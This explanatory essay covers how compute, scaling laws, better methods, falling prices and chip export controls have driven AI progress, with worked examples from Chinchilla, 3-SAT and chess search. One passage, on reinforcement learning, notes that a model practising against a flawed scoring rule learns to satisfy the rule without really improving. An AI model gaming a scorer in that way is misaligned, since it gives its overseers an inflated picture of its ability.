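To train a model on the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives everything before "Lima" and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then calculates the error, which researchers call the loss, as the natural logarithm of one divided by the probability given to "Lima". A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 2.08, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero.

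Next the software works backwards through the network and calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter (an adjustable number) would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model might now give "Lima" a probability of 0.126 instead of 0.125. In practice the software averages over millions of tokens before each adjustment, and it makes hundreds of thousands of adjustments in a large run.

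Learning to guess the next word can produce something like ability because the knowledge or skill that lowers the loss depends on the text. Having stored a fact helps after "The capital of Peru is". Being able to multiply helps after "17 × 24 =", because a general procedure takes up less room than a list of all possible multiplication problems and also works for problems that never appeared in the training text. Having kept track of who was in the library helps near the end of a detective story.

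The text also supplies the right answers, because it already contains the word the model has to predict. Nobody has to mark the model's guesses, so any document can serve as training material. This is a large part of why training could use so much computing power.

The cost is easy to estimate. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens needs

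6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second would need almost 19 years for this.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Those figures belong to Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained to test a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

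L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will continue. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training text. These two terms make up the reducible error, since larger models and more text shrink them. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the data.

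The original constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, because they did not have the raw data. The published formula fitted these dots badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their two other methods. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The new fit also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, with E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37.

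Developers had therefore been making their models too big. Researchers at OpenAI had suggested that someone with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, using the same compute. The table applies the re-fitted formula to both models and to two imaginary ones with more compute.

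| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla with 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

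With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible error falls from 0.157 to 0.104, or by 34 percent. The original constants give a fall of 30 percent. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error, so halving the reducible error takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, depending on the constants.

The total loss falls even less, by under 3 percent for a tenfold increase. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, and an ideal predictor would reach only 16.2 percent. Many tokens are about equally easy for every model, and others are impossible to guess, so the average barely reflects changes in the few that depend on a fact or a line of reasoning.

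A small difference in loss can matter a lot. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, yet on MMLU, a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0. Random guessing gets 25 percent, and human experts get about 90. Chinchilla also scored higher than professional forecasters had expected the best model to score a year later. The scaling law predicts loss quite well, but the model still has to be tested to find out what it can do at that loss.

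The formula has held up fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on newer sets of training runs, and on one of them it accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss. A revised formula accounted for 99.8 percent and mostly predicted runs outside the range of the data better. In one version of the test, the old formula's error on the runs furthest outside that range was about six times as large as the revised formula's.

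However, developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is chosen only to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, so exceeding it doesn't contradict the law. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a company with millions of customers may choose to train a small model on more tokens than the ratio specifies.

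### Experiments, practice and machine-made text

Besides bigger training runs, cheap compute allows more experiments, as Moravec had hoped. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used no run larger than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about half a percent of Chinchilla's compute budget, and still predicted fairly well the best model size for the full budget. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a team can try ten times as many designs for the same money, or try the same designs at a scale closer to that of the final run. Some of what it learns makes the next large run more efficient.

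Compute also lets a model practise. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in a thousand tries. In ten attempts it will almost certainly fail every time and have nothing to learn from, but in 5,000 it has an over 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The software then reinforces the steps that led to that success, so the next one takes fewer tries.

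Sutton saw self-play in board games, where a program improves by playing against itself, as a way to apply massive computation to learning. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won. Work in arithmetic, programming and formal proof can also be checked with little computation. Business plans and poems are much harder to score ten thousand times an hour, and a model that practises against a bad scoring rule gets better at satisfying that rule, even if its plans or poems don't improve.

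Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, owe much of their skill to this sort of practice. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, includes an index of capabilities that combines results from many tests. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Practice doesn't explain the whole difference, because reasoning models also do more calculation for each answer.

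Finally, compute can produce training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, and the supply of human writing worth training on is limited. Developers therefore have models write problems, solutions and explanations, then discard the bad ones and train on the rest. Discarding is essential because a model trained on its own unfiltered output is trained on its own mistakes, whereas a check that rejects wrong solutions adds information the model didn't have. This works at least in subjects where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

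### What got cheaper and what didn't

Computing has become far cheaper over the long run. Moravec reported in 1976 that the price of a given electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

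Training compute has grown much faster than that. For leading language models, it has increased about fivefold every year since 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

The two growth rates don't match because companies have also been spending more. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Dividing five by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.4, which is close to the improvement in chips. The figures cover slightly different periods, but it seems that about three quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, came from larger budgets and the rest from cheaper computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

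When training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold every 17 months, which cuts reducible error by about a third. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, the same increase would take almost six years. Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue through 2030. But Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate $40 billion a year would become more than $2.5 trillion a year in three years. Sutton's essay relies on the falling cost of computation, which could continue for a long time. The recent pace has depended mainly on investors' willingness to pay, which is less reliable.

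### How much of past progress compute explains

Language models are a special case, so it is useful to check whether compute has mattered as much in other fields. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of records from five fields to compare each system's performance with the computing power it used.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
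|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | about 1/3 °F less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to win about 80 percent of the points in a match. To improve by another 242 rating points, the program needs another tenfold increase in compute. In all five fields, exponential growth in computing power produces linear gains. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress in many fields will slow if computing stops getting cheaper.

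The column of percentages shows how closely performance and compute moved together, not how much of the improvement compute caused. Many things move together over several decades. Suppose compute doubled every year but had no effect, while better algorithms added 50 rating points every year. A comparison of the ratings with compute alone would still find that compute "explained" 100 percent of the improvement. Weather forecasters, for example, got faster computers over the years, but they also got satellites, buoys and better models of the atmosphere.

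The chess figures give reason for caution. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so by examining 200 million positions a second. If factors other than compute explain only 12 percent of the variation, it is hard to see how new software could have made up for so much hardware.

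Thompson and colleagues know that correlations in such data don't normally prove causes, so they rely on experiments that engineers in these fields have done. The American weather service, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether it improves. This is a good argument that compute helps, but neither it nor the percentages can establish what share of the historical improvement compute produced.

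Two of the rows are also weak for simpler reasons. Out of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five systems had usable records of their computing power. The oil figures come from a single company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were insufficient or looked wrong. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by more than 200 percentage points. The calculation offsets this impossible rise with an assumption that drilling got harder by 14 points every year. Neither estimate deserves much trust when two such large effects have to cancel each other out. The results for chess and weather are much firmer, and they support the modest claim that computing power was one of the main causes.

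### Moravec's paradox and what has happened since

Moravec is best known for observing that some tasks that are easy for small children are hard for machines. Computers could do algebra and play decent chess long before they could recognise a cup or walk across a room. Pinker wrote in 1994 that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", as quoted in Wikipedia's article *Moravec's paradox*.

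Part of the explanation is that perception only feels easy, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve it and we are unaware of the work our brains do. Another part is the amount of computation perception requires. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec considers the view that existing hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing. He finds this plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second. The paradox therefore implies that as computing gets cheaper, machines should master calculation first and perception much later.

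Benzon had this paradox in mind when he said in 2022 that computing power had been enough to master chess but not images, language or common sense. That was a fair description of the general-purpose models of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene is likely to continue, Chinchilla scored 80.8 percent, while the best system trained specifically for the test scored 93.9 percent.

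The change had already begun in computer vision. Samuel Albanie, whom Benzon quotes in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), had spent months at Oxford designing network structures that built in clever assumptions about images. In early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute beat them, and he spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock. Machines have since become good at producing images too. According to Epoch AI, American adults recognise pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54 percent, barely better than chance.

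Language has followed the same pattern, and mathematicians now use models in their research. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April. Common sense is harder to judge because there is no world champion for a machine to defeat. Models have improved at it greatly but still make mistakes that a child would avoid.

The lack of a ready-made tree to search, which led Benzon to expect trouble, mattered less than one might have thought. Training needs a very large supply of attempts that a machine can score, and ordinary text provides it because each predicted word can be checked against the word that actually comes next. Bodily skills are harder because the internet contains many descriptions of people cracking eggs but very little about how hard their fingers pressed.

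### Necessary but not sufficient

Benzon still holds his view, in a milder form. In *The compute theory of everything* he agrees that AI needs enough compute but calls it "necessary, but not sufficient", because language models have a limited architecture and more compute won't solve all their problems. McCarthy made nearly the same point in his reply to Moravec half a century earlier.

Taken literally, they are right, as the scaling law shows. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better because its developers divided that compute more sensibly between model size and training data. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and put all additional compute into a larger model, then by the re-fitted formula even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the reducible error, because the part caused by limited data would remain. The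 quality of the text matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger collections to help only if the text was good.

But nothing else on the list is enough by itself either. In the 1980s, researchers were already training small networks by working backwards from the error, but they couldn't produce anything like GPT-3 because they had neither the computers nor the text. So saying that compute isn't enough is not very informative unless one adds what is missing and how hard it will be to find.

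Benzon's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) compares AI to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights, wired so that none of them shines until every bulb works. Perhaps researchers had replaced 2,037 bad bulbs before GPT-3 and another 100 with it. Nobody knows how many are left, and Benzon thought the belief that only a few hundred remain, mostly to do with scale, was based on little besides wishful thinking. He concluded from GPT-3 that "the space of possible minds" was even larger than he had thought, whereas Aaronson had concluded that he should worry about AI.

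He is right that nobody can count the bulbs, but in training, people don't have to find and replace them one at a time, or wait until the end for any to light up. A single run on more text can improve arithmetic, translation and programming together, without anyone working on them separately, and models became useful long before they were complete. The string is a better picture of the older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote each piece of knowledge by hand.

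Benzon also has a more specific idea of what is missing. Drawing on work that Miriam Yevick published in 1975, he distinguishes between recognising patterns, which suits complex objects such as faces, and manipulating symbols step by step, which suits logic. He thinks real superintelligence would have to be better at switching between the two, and that this calls for a new architecture. If so, language models should do worst where a long chain of exact steps has to be correct. But the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as long and exact as such a chain can be. Benzon could reasonably reply that Lean itself manipulates symbols, and that a model working with Lean is the sort of combination he recommends. But then the missing part was existing software that the model could learn to use.

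## Better methods: the same ability from less computing

A modern chess program running on a 1994 computer could have matched Kasparov. Researchers call it algorithmic progress when a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. This complicates forecasts that rely on counting chips, because the same chips yield more ability when methods improve.

Researchers measure progress in methods by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute was needed to reach it in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, which means the requirement had halved about every 15 months. The paper also cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds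 of mathematical problem-solving software. Grace found that gains from methods were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, but considered these figures optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast.

Language models are harder to compare because successive models differ in nearly everything. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used records of hundreds of past models to estimate how much of the improvement came from growth in compute, and credited the rest to better methods. They estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Economists often measure productivity the same way, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. But the leftover includes the effects of everything the formula omits, including better training text.

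The estimate is also very uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites a figure from Ho of about threefold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. Over ten years, the bottom of that range compounds to a 58-fold gain, and the top to a hardly believable gain of more than a quintillion-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten.

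### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices are easier to observe than compute, because companies publish their prices but often keep the size of their models secret. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

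In their summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) say the price of achieving a given score falls six times as fast as the price of compute. A price that falls 13-fold a year halves about every three months. At a sixth of that rate, it halves every 19 or 20 months, which is close to Epoch AI's separate figure for AI chips. If sellers passed on all the savings from hardware, cheaper computing would explain about one in six of the halvings. The rest, which had some other cause, made the same score more than eight times cheaper every year.

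Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's model o3 scored 75 percent at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, by their dates, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's capabilities index gives its release date as 16 April, which would make the fall faster.

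But the drop in this example is much steeper than the average, which is 13-fold a year, or about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. Nils Lehr, commenting below their summary, raised the opposite possibility, that AI companies sell at a loss and investors cover the difference.

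Other ways of measuring prices show a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusts them for quality with benchmark scores, and finds that the adjusted price fell by about 52 percent a year. One reason for the gap is that Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers thousands of models, most of which aren't the cheapest. A customer who switches to the best-priced model every month may see prices fall at something like Roodman's rate, but a company that has built its software around one model probably won't.

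Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. If the price of a token halves and the model uses twice as many, the customer pays as much as before, though perhaps for a better answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more costly models. So the price of a fixed level of ability can fall rapidly while the best available answer stays expensive.

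Zhu's index also depends on the choice of tests. When he dropped benchmarks with signs of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training), the ranking of models barely changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total quality-adjusted fall of 0.73. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes a related problem. The Chinese model Qwen3 has seen vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores, while Meta's older Llama 2 saw mostly random web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. That knowledge isn't useful, but the comparison shows that a method that reaches the same score with less computing doesn't always do the same for general ability.

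### Moving the cost from use to training

A developer can also reduce the computing needed for each answer, without a better method, by training a smaller model for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3. Under the re-fitted scaling law, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as many tokens. Training would take 30 percent more computing, but each answer would take only half as much. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as they would at the ratio of text to model size that minimizes training computing.

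Distillation also reduces the computing needed. A developer has a capable model, the teacher, produce many answers and then trains another model, the student, to predict them. The student is usually smaller. If the teacher learned to solve a certain kind of geometry problem through practice, its developer had to spend computing on all the failed attempts. The student can train directly on ten thousand correct solutions, which takes a fraction of the computing.

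The student may get nearly the same score as the teacher, at least on problems like those in the examples. Its price is a poor guide to how much compute it took to create the ability, because most of that compute went into the teacher. Distillation is very good at making an existing ability cheap and widely available, but it is less clear how much it helps a developer at the frontier, who has no better teacher to copy.

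### Savings that only appear at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements in method do not reduce everyone's need for compute by the same factor. The discussion so far has assumed that they do.

They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the transformer's own, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Adding rough estimates from other research for better text and a few more innovations brought the total to about 76-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

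Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can draw directly on all the earlier tokens. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both in a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

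Suppose an old method and a new one have the same error with one unit of compute. Each halving of the reducible error then requires multiplying compute by 100 with the old method and by 50 with the new one.

| Halvings of the error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 8-fold |
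| 4 | 100,000,000 | 6,250,000 | 16-fold |

A university group with 100 units of computing would report that the new method is twice as efficient, while a company with 100 million units would report that it is 16 times as efficient. The university group might overlook the method, since many unimportant changes also appear to double efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute between model size and text as Chinchilla's developers did, rather than as OpenAI's researchers had recommended, cuts it another 3.7-fold. Improvements that work equally well at every scale add only 2.6-fold. Together, the savings multiply to about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of that gain comes from the two changes that depend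 on scale. But at 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over a decade.

The extrapolation is very long. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter its training would take about 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the scale at which they estimate the 352-fold saving. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the 352-fold figure a great deal, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Even with the full 3,360-fold gain, their estimate differs from that of Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5. The evidence that the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size in 2023.

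It also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, which gives an equally correct rate of zero.

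Patel and Han's experiments suggest that much of the gain credited to better methods comes from better training text. They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the internet, and its makers had trained software to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Better text cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Here too the savings overlapped, so together they came to about 15-fold rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

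Patel and Han don't conclude that the work on model design was unimportant. Larger training runs break in many ways, for instance when the adjustments to the parameters suddenly become huge or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on design removed such obstacles, which allowed developers to use more compute. A test with small models would show little of that benefit. It might also overstate the value of carefully chosen text, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre pages as well.

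All this makes it hard to say how much of past progress came from compute and how much from methods. Using a transformer instead of an LSTM would have saved very little compute on a 1990s computer, but it would save most of the compute in a modern data center. If methods and compute multiply each other's effect in this way, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple formula for an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until there is enough training compute to use them. But it also suggests another explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked harder for methods that save it at small scale, and found some. The historical record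 can't rule this out, because the AI industry has never gone a decade with a fixed supply of chips.

### When a method is worth more than any machine

In some kinds of search, a better method achieves more than any conceivable improvement in hardware. Suppose a planner has to make 50 yes-or-no decisions that satisfy a long list of conditions. There are 2^50, or about a quadrillion, combinations, and a computer that checks a billion of them every second needs 13 days to test them all. Each additional decision doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. With 100 decisions, the original computer would need about 40 trillion years.

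This problem is called 3-SAT if each condition lists at most three requirements, each about one decision, and satisfying any one of them is enough to meet the condition. One condition might be that the meeting is in the morning, or Anna is absent, or the large room is free. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight combinations, and exactly one violates such a condition. A program that works through the conditions one after another can therefore try seven combinations for every three decisions instead of eight. With 99 decisions, even this simple method reduces the work about 80-fold.

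Computer scientists found much faster methods over the following decades. Before 2026, the best algorithms with a guaranteed running time needed roughly 2^(0.386n) steps for n decisions. At a billion steps a second, 100 decisions would take about seven minutes instead of 40 trillion years, leaving aside some overhead. Getting the same speed-up from hardware would require a computer about three quintillion times as fast.

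Better methods have also made a large difference in everyday use. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison covering 20 years of SAT solvers, the programs people use for such problems. Modern solvers on old hardware solved about as many problems as old solvers on modern hardware.

All the algorithms with guarantees still had an exponent proportional to n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. If so, better methods could lower the constant in the exponent, but not below c. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

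In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. For large enough problems, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm can also count all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, and there is a computer-checked version of the proof in Lean.

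In practice, much depends on how large "large enough" is. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction shrinks extremely slowly as n, the number of decisions, grows. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million decisions is still about 0.97n, hardly better than trying everything. It would fall below the old 0.386n only when the number of decisions had about 169 digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A smaller constant or a refined algorithm could greatly lower that number, but the proof alone doesn't guarantee a speed-up on any problem that someone wants to solve today.

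Fortnow also explains the result's theoretical limits. Translating other famous problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the advantage disappears. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, the best algorithms still need roughly 2^n steps. The refutation also removes the support for many other claims about hardness, but some of them may still be true for other reasons.

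In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard approach in practice. This kind of solver guesses some of the decisions and works out what follows from them. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of guesses that caused it so that it never tries that combination again. The solver can still take exponential time in the worst case, but practical problems often have enough structure for it to find a solution quickly.

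So a strong guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be useful. The 3-SAT result shows that models can find methods that experts had thought impossible, which is a considerable intellectual achievement. It is weaker evidence that such discoveries will routinely make computing power unnecessary.

### Laboratories short of chips

American export controls have made it difficult for Chinese laboratories to get the most advanced AI chips, so their progress is a rough test of how far good methods can replace compute. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. That gap is smaller than we would expect if only compute mattered, but larger than we would expect if methods could fully replace it.

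If methods became three times as efficient every year and nothing else helped, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about two years to match the leader's present ability. It might take longer, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best methods save less compute at smaller scales.

Better design is probably part of the explanation. In November 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, GLM-5.4 matches those models at about a third of their size. But size is only one factor in training compute, and Z.AI may have made up for the smaller size with more text, more practice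 or better teacher models.

The Chinese laboratories have also relied on distillation from American models. Two people familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that its next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its November release, and one of them said this was partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), in The News International, names DeepSeek as another company whose flagship model has stalled. Distillation makes the natural test harder to interpret. A student model can need little compute because an American company has already done the computing to train its teacher, and in that case the student's success is little evidence of how well methods replace compute.

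The laboratories have also had access to more chips than the rules might suggest. They could rent advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and some chips apparently reached China illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, about a third of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

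Overseas computing power became harder to get on 19 November 2026, when a new American rule began to require licences for large amounts of it. Moonshot AI, one of Z.AI's rivals, usually publishes a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Z.AI's flagship might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later for the same reason. Tencent has also announced a delay to its next model, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributes the delay to the chip controls.

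Moonshot's figure is an expectation reported by anonymous sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has some reason to exaggerate the damage. Still, it is informative that a laboratory with good researchers and years of practice in economizing doesn't expect better methods to make up for the lost chips. If each new model took a fixed amount of computation and nothing else limited the schedule, a doubled interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power comes from abroad. Methods that halved the computation needed would restore the old pace, and at Ho's rate of threefold a year, they would take less than eight months to arrive. But Moonshot's American competitors, which will still have their chips, can use most of the same methods.

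## Computing at the moment of use: search, longer reasoning and more copies

According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, about 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025, and the rest went to training and experiments. Using more computing power for inference can improve the results even if the model stays the same. A program can examine more possibilities before it acts. A model can write out more intermediate steps or attempt the same problem many times, and a company can run more copies of it. The value of an extra chip varies enormously between these uses.

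### Searching the chess tree

Chess is the simplest case because, as Benzon pointed out, its rules generate the tree of possible continuations. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so each half-move (one player's turn) multiplies the number of positions by about 35. That gives 1,225 positions after two half-moves, about 1.5 million after four and 2.3 trillion after eight.

No computer can follow this tree to the end of the game. A chess program stops at some depth and scores each position there, for instance by counting the pieces and judging how safe the kings are. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will always choose the move that scores best for their side.

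Since the tree grows exponentially, faster hardware adds surprisingly little depth. A computer that is a thousand times as fast can search only

log(1,000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9

half-moves deeper, or about one more move by each player.

Pruning roughly doubles this. Suppose the program has already found that a certain knight move keeps the game level, and is now considering a bishop move. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen, it can reject the bishop move without examining the other 34 replies. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need about 3 million positions to search eight half-moves deep, instead of 2.3 trillion. Each further half-move would then multiply the work by the square root of 35, about 5.9, and the thousandfold speed-up would add 3.9 half-moves. Programs can't identify the best moves in advance, but they can predict them well enough to get much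 of this benefit.

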